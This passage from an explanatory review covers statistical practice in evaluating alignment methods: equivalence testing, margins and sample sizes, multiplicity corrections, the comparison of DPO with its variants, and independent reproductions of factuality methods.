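The two models count as equivalent if $z_{\text{loss}}$ is above 1.645 and $z_{\text{gain}}$ is below −1.645. This is the same as requiring the whole 90% interval for the change to lie between $-\varepsilon$ and $+\varepsilon$. With only a few training runs, the cut-offs should come from Student's t distribution. A claim of no harm requires only non-inferiority, because an improvement does not count against it.

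Suppose the two models in the example above disagreed on 60 of the 500 questions. The paired standard error is then 1.55 points. With a 5-point margin, $z_{\text{loss}}$ is 1.94 and $z_{\text{gain}}$ is −4.5, so the models count as equivalent. With a 2-point margin, $z_{\text{loss}}$ is zero, so the test does not establish equivalence.

The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) is stricter and uses the 95% interval, which limits the chance of a false conclusion to 2.5%. Here, the lower end of that interval is −5.03, so the model would just miss even the 5-point margin.

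Whether a difference is statistically significant is a separate question from whether two methods are equivalent. *MoE-Sieve* (2026) compared ordinary LoRA fine-tuning with a more efficient version over eight seeds. On one benchmark, the scores differed by 0.73 points, which was significant (p < 0.001) but still equivalent at a 1-point margin. On another, they differed by only 0.30 points, which was not significant (p = 0.77), but the results were too noisy to establish equivalence even at a 2-point margin.

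### Choosing the margin

Any two models count as equivalent if the margin is wide enough, so the choice of margin needs justification. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers and computer scientists, recommends basing it on something substantive, such as a service agreement or a known noise level, instead of a round number. The European Medicines Agency's earlier *Guideline on the choice of the non-inferiority margin* requires both clinical and statistical grounds and offers no rule that fits every case. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) uses a preregistered 2-point margin for accuracy, but advises a smaller one where mistakes have serious consequences.

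A margin in percentage points can be misleading when scores are close to 100%. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, Yuan (2026) trained a small model with a variant of DPO and tested it on three tasks involving company filings, with 160 questions each. The plan set a margin of ±5 points and used eight seeds. The table gives scores in percent and changes in points.

| Task | Before | After | Change | 90% interval over seeds | 90% interval over questions |
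|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting details | 97.50 | 96.95 | −0.55 | −2.07 to 0.98 | −1.80 to 0.86 |
| Writing tool calls | 98.75 | 95.23 | −3.52 | −4.56 to −2.47 | −5.31 to −1.95 |
| Sorting requests | 93.75 | 63.59 | −30.16 | −35.65 to −24.66 | −34.92 to −25.47 |

Yuan required both intervals and at least seven of the eight seeds to fall within the margin. Only the first task passed. Tool calls would have passed if Yuan had considered only the variation between seeds, but the losses clustered on a few questions, which widened the other interval. The error rate on tool calls nearly quadrupled, from 1.25% to 4.77%. With more questions, the same change could have passed as equivalent, so a margin of 5 points was probably too generous for a task on which the model had made so few errors.

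Small permitted losses can also add up. If a developer applies five methods in turn and allows each to lower the score by up to 2 points, the final model could score almost 10 points lower than the first.

Researchers who choose the margin after seeing the results can pick one that their method passes. *PRISM* (2026), a study of models that call software tools, tested a ±7-point margin at a reviewer's suggestion after the main results were known. All five comparisons passed, and the paper properly labels the analysis exploratory. *MoE-Sieve* reports results for margins of 1, 2 and 3 points, which at least lets readers choose among them.

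Many papers set no margin. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) audited 16 claims that a compressed model (one stored in less memory) performs as well as the original. None stated a margin in advance, and ten included no number. Alignment researchers seem to have adopted these tests only recently. Yuan knows of no earlier DPO study that used a preregistered equivalence test as its main check on capability.

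Sometimes a method does reduce performance elsewhere. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that its method lost 0.9 to 3.0 points on MMLU compared with standard DPO, averaged over three seeds, while cutting harmful responses by 13.6 points. Many developers would accept that tradeoff. The paper describes the loss as one to three points on a single benchmark, but one of its three models also lost 3.2 points on HellaSwag, a test of common sense.

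### How much testing a 2-point margin requires

The number of questions a test needs depends mostly on how often the two models disagree. Miller's formula for the size of a paired comparison also works for a non-inferiority test, with the margin $\varepsilon$ in place of the true difference. If the true change is zero and the models disagree on a share $V$ of the questions, a one-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power needs about $6.18\,V/\varepsilon^2$ questions. Singh collected 1,707 comparisons between compressed models and their originals and found a median disagreement of 12%, as in the example of 60 questions out of 500. Alignment training may change more answers than compression does, which would require more questions. The table uses 12% for the paired tests and a score of 70% for the unpaired one.

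| Margin (points) | Non-inferiority, paired | Equivalence, paired | Non-inferiority, unpaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7,420 | 10,277 | 25,967 |
| 2 | 1,855 | 2,570 | 6,492 |
| 3 | 825 | 1,142 | 2,886 |
| 5 | 297 | 412 | 1,039 |

Singh says 1,855 questions are needed to show equivalence within 2 points, but TOST has only about 60% power with that many. Reaching 80% power takes about 2,570, because the test has to rule out differences beyond both ends of the margin.

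These are also best cases, since they assume that the method doesn't lower scores at all. If it lowers them by 1 point, a paired non-inferiority test needs about 7,400 questions to distinguish that from a 2-point loss. Few published evaluations are large enough to show whether a method does harm. In the more recent part of Singh's collection, 78% of comparisons showed neither a significant difference nor equivalence at 2 points.

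*Stateful CARS* (2026), which tests a way of making AI agents follow a policy, set a 10-point margin for the agents' usefulness but had only 15 tasks. In four of six versions of the experiment, the interval was wider than the margin. The paper treats the effect on usefulness as unresolved and estimates that resolving it would take ten to a hundred times as many tasks.

Adding more test questions doesn't make up for too few training runs. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, revisit a comparison of two training methods that used two runs per method. The score was AUROC, which measures how well a model separates two classes and is 1 when it separates them perfectly. The methods differed by less than 0.006, but an equivalence test with a margin of 0.01 failed (p = 0.33). They calculate that the test had about a 3%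 chance of passing with two runs per method. For an 80% chance, it needed twelve runs per method, even if the methods were exactly equal.

The same reasoning applies when a team compares a model trained with an alignment method to its fixed starting model. If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 2 points, the team needs about eight training runs for an 80% chance of showing that the method lowers the average score by less than 2 points. This assumes that the method does not actually lower the average score and that the team measures each model's score without error.

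### Corrections can hide harm

Correcting for multiple comparisons guards against false claims of benefit, but it makes real harm easier to miss when the tests look for harm. Suppose a method truly lowers scores by 4 points on one of ten benchmarks, with a paired standard error of 1.55 points. An uncorrected test will detect the loss 73% of the time, but a Bonferroni correction for ten tests reduces this to 41%. *Regulatory issues with multiplicity* (Benda, 2017), a set of slides on European drug regulation, calls adjustment "counterproductive" when the tests are meant to flag possible risks.

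Without a correction, some flags will be false alarms. Even if a method is harmless, there is a 22% chance that at least one of ten independent benchmarks will show a significant loss. The team can check a flagged benchmark with new questions and new seeds, and this extra work is usually a smaller problem than releasing a damaged model.

A claim of no harm on every benchmark requires every non-inferiority test to pass. Like a claim of improvement on every benchmark, it needs no correction, and Yuan made none for the three tasks, but the combined test has low power. Even if the method were harmless, a team would need about 4,000 questions per benchmark, instead of the 1,855 needed for a single test, to have an 80% chance of passing all ten independent tests with a 2-point margin. If a paper tests ten benchmarks but claims no harm only on those that passed, it does need a correction, because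 it is selecting its successes.

### When the benchmark can't detect harm

Neither test protects against a benchmark that responds poorly to real differences. The European Medicines Agency calls the ability to detect such differences "assay sensitivity". A trial without it is unlikely to show a false benefit, but it can easily make an inferior drug look as good as the standard one. A benchmark has the same defect if it is so easy that every model scores near the maximum, or so hard that every model scores near chance. Adding questions of the same kind does not fix this, because it only makes the misleading result more precise.

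Drug trials can check whether they are able to detect a difference by including a placebo group, since a trial that can't distinguish a working drug from a placebo probably can't compare two drugs either. An alignment team could deliberately damage a copy of its model and confirm that its benchmark score falls. Chen and colleagues, whose AI agents searched for ways to fix alignment failures, found that their small models' accuracy on the school mathematics test GSM8K collapsed when the models had to answer without showing any working. Further damage would have been hard to see, so the researchers let the models reason step by step.

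### A capability check that can miss a ten-point loss

Chen and colleagues also required every method to pass a capability check. A method failed only if the trained model's 95% interval on some benchmark lay entirely below the untrained model's. The check used 300 questions from MMLU, 200 from GSM8K and 200 from IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions. The table shows roughly how large a measured loss could be without failing the check, calculated with the normal formula.

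| Score before training | Largest loss on 300 questions | Largest loss on 200 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 11.2 points | 13.6 points |
| 60% | 11.2 points | 13.7 points |
| 70% | 10.7 points | 13.2 points |
| 80% | 9.7 points | 12.0 points |

Chen and colleagues give a similar range, 11 to 13 points. The rule is so lenient partly because two intervals can overlap even when the difference between the scores is significant. For a model that starts at 70% on 200 questions, an unpaired test would flag a loss of about 9.3 points or more. A paired test would flag a loss of about 4.8 points or more if the two models disagreed on 12% of the questions.

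The true loss can also be larger than the measured one. A method that lowers a model's true score from 70% to 60% would pass the check on 200 questions about three quarters of the time.

The results suggest that this mattered. With the winning methods, MMLU scores held steady or rose for eight of the ten alignment failures, but GSM8K fell by 10 points for reward hacking. IFEval fell for all ten, by 9.5 to 12.0 points in five cases. On 200 questions, a 10-point drop is significant in an ordinary unpaired test whatever the starting score. If each score were equally likely to rise or fall, all ten would fall only about once in a thousand times. Some of the failures share an untrained model and its baseline score, so the ten results are not fully independent, but the pattern still suggests that the winning methods made the models worse at following instructions.

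Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their check "rules out a collapse rather than certifying that capability is unchanged". Their summary that the methods largely preserve general capability is fair for MMLU but too generous for IFEval. The search itself may have added to the loss of capability, because it ranked the methods that passed the check by safety alone. A method that lost several points of capability but gained a little safety would have moved up the leaderboard.

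A quick check makes sense during the search, because the agents submitted about 1,600 methods and each had to be checked within minutes. The winners need a stricter test, and there are only ten of them. The team could retrain each winner with several seeds, test it on as many of the public questions as possible, and accept it only if the interval for the change in score excludes a drop larger than a margin set beforehand. MMLU alone has 14,042 test questions, far more than a 2-point margin would normally require.

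## Do the many variants of direct preference optimization beat the original?

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. It is one of the most popular alignment methods, and researchers have published dozens of variants since 2023, usually reporting a gain over the original. Testing many variants against one baseline creates a multiple comparisons problem. DPO is also sensitive to its settings, so a variant can outperform DPO because its inventors tuned it better than they tuned the baseline.

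### How DPO works

A loss is a number that training tries to make small. For a prompt with preferred answer $y_w$ and rejected answer $y_l$, the DPO loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p(y_w)}{p_0(y_w)}-\log\frac{p(y_l)}{p_0(y_l)}\right]\right)$$

- $p(y)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer $y$, and $p_0(y)$ is the probability under the reference model, a frozen copy of the starting model.
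- The first logarithm measures how much more likely the preferred answer has become since training began. The second does the same for the rejected answer.
- $\beta$ is a constant that scales the difference between them.
- The sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1, the predicted probability that a person would prefer $y_w$.
- The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, so it approaches zero as the prediction approaches certainty.

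At the start of training both ratios are 1, the predicted probability is 50% and the loss is 0.69. If training then doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, the difference in brackets becomes $\log 4$, or 1.39. With $\beta=1$, the predicted probability is then 80% and the loss is 0.22. With $\beta=0.1$, the predicted probability is only 53%, so the model has to move much further from the reference to reach the same loss.

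The loss depends only on the difference between the two logarithms. Halving the probability of the preferred answer and cutting the rejected one's to an eighth would give the same loss. DPO can therefore make good answers less likely. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) saw this happen when they trained a Llama model in *Towards Improved Preference Optimization Pipeline*.

### What the variants change

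| Variant | Main change | Reference model? |
|---|---|---|
| IPO | Aims for a fixed gap between the two logarithms instead of an ever larger one | Yes |
| KTO | Learns from single answers marked good or bad instead of pairs | Yes |
| DPOP | Adds a penalty if the preferred answer becomes less likely than under the reference model | Yes |
| ORPO | Adds ordinary training on the preferred answer and compares the odds of the two answers | No |
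| SimPO | Compares average log-probabilities per token and requires a minimum margin | No |

IPO replaces the sigmoid and the logarithm around it with a squared error. Its loss is $(\Delta-1/(2\beta))^2$, where $\Delta$ is the difference in brackets, so the loss grows again once $\Delta$ exceeds $1/(2\beta)$. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as a way to avoid overfitting to noisy preferences.

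SimPO changes more. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}}=-\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log p(y_w)-\frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log p(y_l)-\gamma\right)$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in an answer and $\gamma$ is the margin. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, argue that DPO optimizes the wrong quantity, because a model writes its answers without consulting a reference model. After DPO training, the preferred answer had the higher average log-probability in only about half of their training pairs.

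Meng and colleagues report that SimPO beat DPO by up to 6.4 percentage points on AlpacaEval 2 and up to 7.5 points on Arena-Hard, two chat benchmarks with LLM judges. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 prompts, so a 6.4-point gain is roughly three times the standard error from the choice of prompts and is unlikely to be due to a lucky set of prompts.

Six of the seven older methods in the same comparison scored below DPO on both Mistral models on AlpacaEval 2, with scores adjusted for answer length. On Arena-Hard, however, five of those six scored above DPO on one of those models, and a variant called CPO also beat SimPO. A team that used only one of these benchmarks could have concluded that most of the older methods were better than DPO or that most were worse, depending on which benchmark it chose.

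*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) similarly reports that its new method beats all the baselines by about 6 points on a Llama model, while KTO, CPO and many other variants fail to beat DPO. Such results could mean that each new idea improves on the last, but they would also appear if teams put more effort into their own method than into the baselines.

### Nineteen tests against DPO

Xiaoyi Li's *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* compares DPO with 19 variants and was not written to promote any one of them. Li trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a small open model, five times with each of the 20 losses. The preference pairs came from the model's own attempts at school mathematics problems, and the test was the 1,319 questions of GSM8K. The significance threshold for each variant's comparison with DPO was $0.05/19=0.0026$, using the Bonferroni correction. The table shows selected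 results, in percent and percentage points.

| Loss | Average score | Difference from DPO | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.89 | +4.12 | 0.013 |
| DPOP | 53.62 | +3.85 | 0.019 |
| SPPO | 52.60 | +2.84 | 0.052 |
| IPO | 52.36 | +2.59 | 0.061 |
| KTO | 50.48 | +0.71 | 0.621 |
| DPO | 49.76 | | |
| AlphaPO | 41.68 | −8.08 | 0.020 |
| SimPO | 38.23 | −11.54 | <0.0001 |

Without a correction, two variants are significantly better than DPO and two are significantly worse. With Bonferroni, only SimPO's deficit remains significant. Holm's correction and Benjamini-Hochberg give the same result. ORPO's p-value, the second smallest, is above Holm's limit of 0.0028. The fourth-smallest p-value, 0.020, is above its Benjamini-Hochberg limit of 0.011, and none of the larger ones meets its limit.

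Li concludes that "the upside is noise, the downside is real" and that practitioners can safely use the original DPO. This conclusion depends on the number of training runs but not on the choice of correction.

### What five runs can't rule out

The paper states that five seeds give 80% power to detect a difference of 1 point, which is far too optimistic. DPO's scores had a standard deviation of 2.27 points between seeds. If a variant's scores vary as much, a test with five seeds at the 0.0026 threshold has 80% power only for a difference of about 7.7 points. It would detect a true gain of 4 points less than one time in five, and a true gain of 2 points about one time in fifty. Reaching 80% power would take about 12 runs per loss for a 4-point gain and about 40 for a 2-point gain.

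The 95% interval for ORPO's advantage over DPO is about 1.3 to 6.9 points. Widening it to account for all 19 tests gives about −2 to +10 points. These data can't establish that ORPO is better, and they give even less support to the claim that it isn't.

Testing all the losses together leads to a different conclusion than the 19 separate tests. Without SimPO and AlphaPO, which did much worse than the rest, the averages of the remaining 18 losses have a variance of 5.8, while seed noise alone would produce about 1.1. A ratio that large would very rarely occur by chance, so at least some of these losses probably differ.

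The hierarchical formula that shrank Forthright's gains almost to nothing has much less effect here, because about 80% of the variation between the 18 averages appears to be real. It shrinks ORPO's lead over DPO from 4.1 points to about 3.3, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.7 to 6.0. This calculation assumes equal seed noise for every loss and leaves out noise from the questions, so some of the differences may be specific to these 1,319 problems. Even so, ORPO was probably better than DPO in this experiment.

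ORPO and DPOP may do well on school mathematics because imitating a correct solution helps more there than comparing two answers. ORPO trains directly on the preferred answers, and DPOP prevents them from becoming less likely. In a related experiment by Li, ordinary fine-tuning on correct solutions scored 54.4%, about the same as ORPO and DPOP. On AlpacaEval 2, however, Chen, Liu and colleagues found that a strong DPOP penalty made models worse than plain DPO.

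### Were the five runs really different?

Li found a bug after the first experiments. The training program never passed the seed to the component that shuffles the training examples, which always used seed 0, so runs with different seeds were identical. DPO on the 1.5B model scored exactly 51.18% with each of three seeds. After Li fixed the bug, it scored 49.58%, 49.43% and 48.22%.

The fault affected the original fine-tuning and preference-training runs in Li's main comparison, which covered four model sizes. The reinforcement learning runs varied normally. Li then retrained five methods on the 1.5B model with three seeds each, and some of the 3B models with one or two seeds. The results for the 0.5B and 7B models still come from the faulty program.

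The paper is inconsistent about whether the same fault affected the 100 runs behind the 19 tests. An appendix says the fault caused 12 of the 20 losses to end training with identical loss values on all five seeds. But the results table shows scores that vary between seeds for all 20 losses. Identical models should not produce different scores, because Li's tests involved no random sampling of answers. The averages also resemble those from the repaired runs. SimPO averaged 38.2% in the 20-loss comparison and 38.7% after the repair, but 43.4% with the fault.

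Most likely, the 100 runs used the repaired program and the remark about identical losses describes an earlier version. If each of the 12 losses had only one distinct run, their p-values would be meaningless.

The repaired runs also offer some evidence for IPO. All three IPO runs beat all three DPO runs, by 3.2 points on average. Li cites the narrow range of scores as evidence that the loss matters little, but the kind of test Li used elsewhere gives p of about 0.01 for this difference. That would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for the three losses compared with DPO in those runs. Three runs each is very few, and the seeds may overlap with those in the larger comparison, so this isn't independent confirmation, but it does weaken the case that no variant helps.

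### Why SimPO came last, and then first

Li used the same learning rate for all 20 losses. Li ran SimPO with $\beta=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.5$, despite reporting that each method used its published defaults. Meng and colleagues recommend a $\beta$ between 2.0 and 2.5, which is at least 20 times as large.

This matters because SimPO's margin requires the average log-probabilities of the two answers to differ by $\gamma/\beta$. With Li's settings, that difference is 5, so a typical token in the preferred answer would have to be about 150 times as likely as one in the rejected answer. With $\beta=2$, it would have to be only 1.3 times as likely. SimPO's last place is therefore weak evidence against SimPO used as its inventors intended. Li argues that tuning is unlikely to change the overall conclusion, but did not test this by tuning the variants.

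With the same settings, SimPO came first on the 7B model, with 85.8% against 83.9% for DPO. Li describes this as a complete reversal caused by model size. But the gap is only 26 questions and comes from effectively one training run per method. A test that treats the two scores as independent gives p = 0.16.

The ranking of the methods also depends on the scoring rule. Li's main rule accepts an answer only in the expected format, while a more flexible rule also accepts answers written in other ways.

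| Method on the 7B model | Strict scoring | Flexible scoring |
|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 85.82 | 80.97 |
| DPO | 83.85 | 84.99 |
| IPO | 81.35 | 83.09 |
| KTO | 80.21 | 82.49 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 76.42 | 80.29 |

With flexible scoring, DPO ranks first and SimPO fourth. On the 3B model, training with DPO raised the score from 10.7% to 16.5% under the strict rule but lowered it from 62.9% to 42.9% under the flexible one. On the 1.5B model, the two rules gave similar scores for the five methods Li checked, so formatting probably doesn't explain the results of the 19 tests.

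A mathematics test also can't measure most of what the variants were designed to improve. SimPO, for example, was meant to improve chat answers without making them longer, but GSM8K checks only the final number. Li found almost no differences between methods on other benchmarks either, with scores on 5,000 harder mathematics problems varying by 0.54 points. But all the models had trained on GSM8K problems, so these results are weak evidence of how the losses would compare after training on safety or chat data. The experiment supports only the conclusion that, with these settings, none of the 19 variants clearly improved a small model's mathematics scores.

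### Tuning is a hidden comparison

Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024) report in *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with *PO* that researchers in this field often undertune their baselines, comparing the best of many settings for a new method with a baseline at its default settings. The results table then shows only one of the many comparisons the researchers made.

Tuning both methods doesn't solve the problem if one is tuned over more settings. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) lists three values of $\beta$ for DPO. For its own version of DPO, it lists three values of $\beta$ and five of a second constant, which makes 15 combinations. If all the settings were equally good and each score had independent noise of 2 points, the best of 15 would beat the best of three by about 1.8 points on average.

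DPO's settings can matter more than most claimed improvements to it. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) trained models of five sizes with many combinations of learning rate and $\beta$. They rated the models' chat answers on the Elo scale, which converts a difference in ratings into a probability of winning. Among 16 combinations tested on a 4B model, the best beat the worst by about 295 points, a win rate of 84.5%. DPO improved on the starting model by 176 points, a win rate of 73.3%, but the worst settings made the model worse than it was before DPO.

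Each combination had only one training seed, so noise widens the range of results. Even if all 16 settings were equally good, the best and worst would differ by about 3.5 standard deviations from noise alone. Still, a baseline with poor settings could make almost any variant look good.

Copying settings from an earlier paper is risky too. When Mahadik and colleagues used the 1.7B model's best settings on the 4B model, they got the worst result of the nine combinations they compared. For the 8B and 14B models, the best settings on the first preference dataset were the worst on the second. These rankings combined chat benchmarks with tests of knowledge and reasoning.

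Choosing settings by the loss on held-out preference pairs didn't work well either. Across model sizes, that loss had a rank correlation of only 0.18 with chat performance. It worked better to stop each run after about 30% of training and test the model at that point. These early scores had a rank correlation of 0.63 to 0.90 with the final ones, depending on model size. A team could use them to tune its baseline with much less compute.

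### Comparisons that tuned every method

Ahrabian and colleagues used a grid search to tune DPO, SimPO and LN-DPO, a version of DPO that normalizes for answer length. They trained a Phi-3 model on safety and helpfulness data and scored its answers with a separate reward model, which predicts how people would rate them. With each method at its best settings, DPO scored 1.6 and the three methods were within 0.05 points of each other. The best SimPO model beat the best DPO model on 51.1% of prompts and lost on 47.5%. SimPO's answers were 23% shorter, which some users would value.

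This comparison tried 24 combinations of SimPO's own constants but only five values of $\beta$ for DPO. SimPO therefore had more chances of a lucky best score, yet its lead was still tiny.

*PORT* (Lahlou, Abubaker and Hacid, 2024) tuned each method separately for GSM8K with an 11B model. DPO scored 58.9%, IPO 56.4%, ORPO 55.4% and KTO 54.6%. If we treat the scores as independent, only KTO's is significantly lower than DPO's, and not after correcting for three comparisons. ORPO outscored DPO in Li's experiment but not in this one, though the two used different models, training data and settings.

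*RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 algorithms in more than 3,500 training runs. Every algorithm had the same budget, a search over three settings with three values each. The final comparison measured how often each trained model beat the starting model on 200 prompts, as judged by a 7B model. The table shows these win rates, in percent, for DPO and its relatives.

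| Method | Summarizing posts | Helpful and harmless answers |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 69 | 69 |
| IPO | 69 | 51 |
| GPO | 64 | 49 |
| DRO | 61 | 58 |
| KTO | 57 | 59 |
| EXO | 51 | 48 |
| SLiC | 48 | 52 |

None of the six alternatives beat DPO on either task. A smaller judge scored IPO above DPO on summaries, 66% to 62%, but 200 prompts are too few to distinguish scores that close. DPO's 18-point lead over IPO on the second task is much too large for the choice of prompts to explain.

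These results don't settle whether the variants beat ordinary DPO. The models had only 2 billion parameters, the judge was right about 70% of the time, and the experiments left out SimPO and ORPO. The version of DPO tested also collected new preference pairs during training, whereas ordinary DPO uses a fixed dataset. In all three experiments, DPO did best at the lowest learning rate tested, so an even lower rate might have improved it further.

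### Are some variants easier to tune?

Defenders of the variants can accept that well-tuned methods perform about equally and still prefer a variant, because few users can run a large search and they may care more about how a method does after two or three attempts. Ahrabian and colleagues make this argument for SimPO and LN-DPO, whose average scores across all settings were higher than DPO's. Many DPO runs failed to improve on the starting model. When the researchers compared models at the 75th percentile of each method's runs instead of the best ones, DPO's win rate against SimPO fell from 47.5% to 44.3%.

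The better choice can depend on the budget, as an invented example shows. Suppose DPO has four settings, which score 50, 50, 50 and 60, and a variant has four that score 57, 57, 57 and 59. The table gives the expected best score for a user who picks settings at random, with repeats allowed.

| Attempts | DPO | Variant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.5 | 57.5 |
| 2 | 54.4 | 57.9 |
| 4 | 56.8 | 58.4 |
| 8 | 59.0 | 58.8 |

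The variant is the better choice for someone with up to four attempts, although DPO has the highest possible score. Papers could report such a curve for every method instead of a single best result.

However, the curve depends on which settings are searched. Ahrabian and colleagues varied DPO's $\beta$ from 0.01 to 0.5, a fifty-fold range, but SimPO's only from 1.0 to 2.5. They widened the ranges until performance levelled off or became erratic, but SimPO's range was close to the values its inventors had recommended. Some of SimPO's apparent robustness may therefore come from starting the search near good values. In Li's experiment, SimPO with $\beta=0.1$, which is outside that range, finished last of 20.

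Meng and colleagues still make the strongest published case that a variant, their own SimPO, beats DPO outright. They say that tuning is crucial for every method they tested, including DPO, and SimPO beat DPO on both AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard with both Mistral models. Ahrabian and colleagues' near-tie on safety and helpfulness data suggests that SimPO's advantage isn't as large on every model and dataset. A user with enough compute for a proper search has little reason to expect a large gain from switching losses, but a user with enough for only a few runs may do better with SimPO at its recommended settings than with DPO at settings borrowed from another model.

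## How often do reported gains survive reanalysis?

Independent comparisons of DPO variants found few clear winners, but those variants are only one family of alignment methods. Nobody has re-tested a representative sample of the rest, so there is no reliable estimate of how many reported gains are real. In the existing re-tests, some gains held up well, others shrank or disappeared, and at least one published score was reproduced without supporting the claim based on it.

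### Five methods for making models more factual

In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) rebuilt five published methods for reducing the number of false statements a model makes. They first tried to reproduce each method's published results in its original setup. They then applied all five to the same base model and compared them under a shared evaluation setup.

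- FLAME fine-tunes a model partly on its own answers, so that training doesn't push it to state facts it never learned. It then uses a form of DPO that prefers the more accurate of two answers.
- FactAlign uses the DPO variant KTO, with individual sentences marked good or bad as well as whole answers.
- KnowRL, FactGRPO and FAITH use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a reward rule scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. KnowRL rewards right answers and admissions of ignorance. FactGRPO rewards answers with many well-supported claims. FAITH's reward depends on whether the model seems to know the answer.

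None of the five reproduced completely. FLAME's main claim held, but the gain was about half the published size. Amatya and colleagues retrained it on Llama 2 70B and checked the facts in 183 biographies. FLAME scored 54.2, 2.6 points more than ordinary fine-tuning followed by DPO, compared with a published gain of 5.6 points. Its gain over ordinary fine-tuning alone was 0.3 points, compared with 3.2 in the original paper. FLAME's advantage in the reproduction therefore came mostly from avoiding the loss of accuracy that ordinary DPO caused.

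The original paper also claimed that FLAME made models more factual without making them less helpful, because an LLM judge preferred its answers to the standard model's in 51.2% of comparisons. In the reproduction, the figure was only 37.7%. The benchmark has 805 prompts, so the standard error is about 1.7 percentage points, and an unlucky set of prompts can't explain the gap. Differences in the reproduction might explain it, because the FLAME team hadn't released its reward models and OpenAI had retired the original judge, so Amatya and colleagues used substitutes for both.

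Amatya and colleagues found a gain from FactAlign when they tested the released model, but not when they trained a smaller model themselves. Their first test of the released model showed a gain of 2.7 points. But when they scored one model twice on 64 prompts, the two scores differed by 1.5 points, with an interval of −2.1 to 5.0, so noise in the scoring could have produced the whole gain. They then scored the released model and its starting model together on the same 190 prompts. The gain was again 2.7 points, now with an interval of 1.3 to 4.2. When they trained the smaller model with FactAlign, its score fell by 2.6 points, whereas the original paper had reported a rise of 24.8. However, they had left out one part of the training data, and the original paper had also found no gain without it.

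Reanalysis of KnowRL's released model reproduced the published gain in accuracy, but the trained model answered fewer questions correctly than the starting model. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, accuracy rose from 2.0% to 5.7%, compared with the published rise from 1.9% to 4.6%. This measure counts only the questions that a model tries to answer. The starting model declined 10% of the 500 questions and got nine right, while the trained model declined 93% and got two right out of the remaining 35.

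Part of KnowRL's reward favours this behaviour. A right answer earns 2 points, a wrong one −1 and a refusal 1. If the model has a probability $p$ of being right, an attempt earns on average

$$2p-(1-p)=3p-1$$

which is more than a refusal earns only if $p$ is above two thirds. A model that knows the answers to few of its training questions does best by declining nearly all of them.

The other two reproductions were incomplete. Amatya and colleagues ran FactGRPO for about a tenth of the published training steps. Precision, the share of an answer's claims that evidence supports, rose by 1.1 points on biographies and 2.8 points on general questions, compared with published gains of 21.2 and 19.5. They ran FAITH without its last stage, which corrects answers by looking up facts, because they lacked the necessary files. FAITH's reinforcement learning added 0.3 points on average, compared with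 1.2 points in the original paper's test without that stage.

### The same five methods on one base model

For the shared comparison, Amatya and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with each method and compared each resulting model with the starting model. They evaluated the models on SimpleQA, TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) and two sets of prompts that call for long answers. They used paired statistical tests throughout and applied Holm's correction for multiple comparisons.

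Long answers need two measures, because a model can avoid mistakes by saying very little. If an answer makes $T$ claims and evidence supports $S$ of them, its precision $P$, recall $R_K$ and combined score $F_1$ are

$$P=\frac{S}{T},\qquad R_K=\min\left(1,\frac{S}{K}\right),\qquad F_1=\frac{2PR_K}{P+R_K}$$

where $K$ is the number of supported claims that earns full recall, set at 20 for biographies. A biography with 12 supported claims out of 28 has a precision of 43%, a recall of 60% and a combined score of 50%. An answer that makes a single correct claim has a precision of 100% but a combined score below 10%.

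In the table, all scores are percentages, and the biography columns count a supported claim only if it is relevant to the question.

| Model | SimpleQA | TruthfulQA | Biographies, precision | Biographies, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 3.4 | 41.6 | 28.3 | 32.5 |
| FLAME | 3.2 | 42.4 | 29.4 | 32.4 |
| FactAlign | 3.2 | 43.5 | 28.4 | 32.6 |
| KnowRL | 3.2 | 40.3 | 23.7 | 29.1 |
| FactGRPO | 5.2 | 23.1 | 30.1 | 34.2 |
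| FAITH | 4.9 | 17.0 | 37.2 | 3.6 |

Only two of the improvements in the table are statistically significant. The larger one, FAITH's precision on biographies, is an artifact of the model making hardly any claims. FAITH trains the model on short answers to quiz-like questions, and after this training its average biography fell from 274 words to three.

On the other set of long-answer prompts, FAITH's precision was 10.1%, because most of its answers contained no checkable claims and the scoring rule gave those answers zero. Excluding those answers raises its precision to 78.1%, compared with 61.8% for the untrained model under the original rule. A team that made this one defensible-sounding choice and reported only precision could have claimed a gain of 16 points.

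The other significant improvement, a 1.7-point rise in FactGRPO's combined score on biographies, depends on the value of $K$. Amatya and colleagues set $K$ at 20, the median number of claims in an earlier group of models' answers. Including their final FactGRPO model would have raised the median to 23, and at that value the gain is no longer significant. When they checked claims against Wikipedia instead of web search, they found some support for FactGRPO, whose precision was then significantly higher than the untrained model's. But reinforcement learning may not be the cause. Before they excluded irrelevant claims, the model scored 39.4% after fine-tuning on example answers and 38.3% after reinforcement learning.

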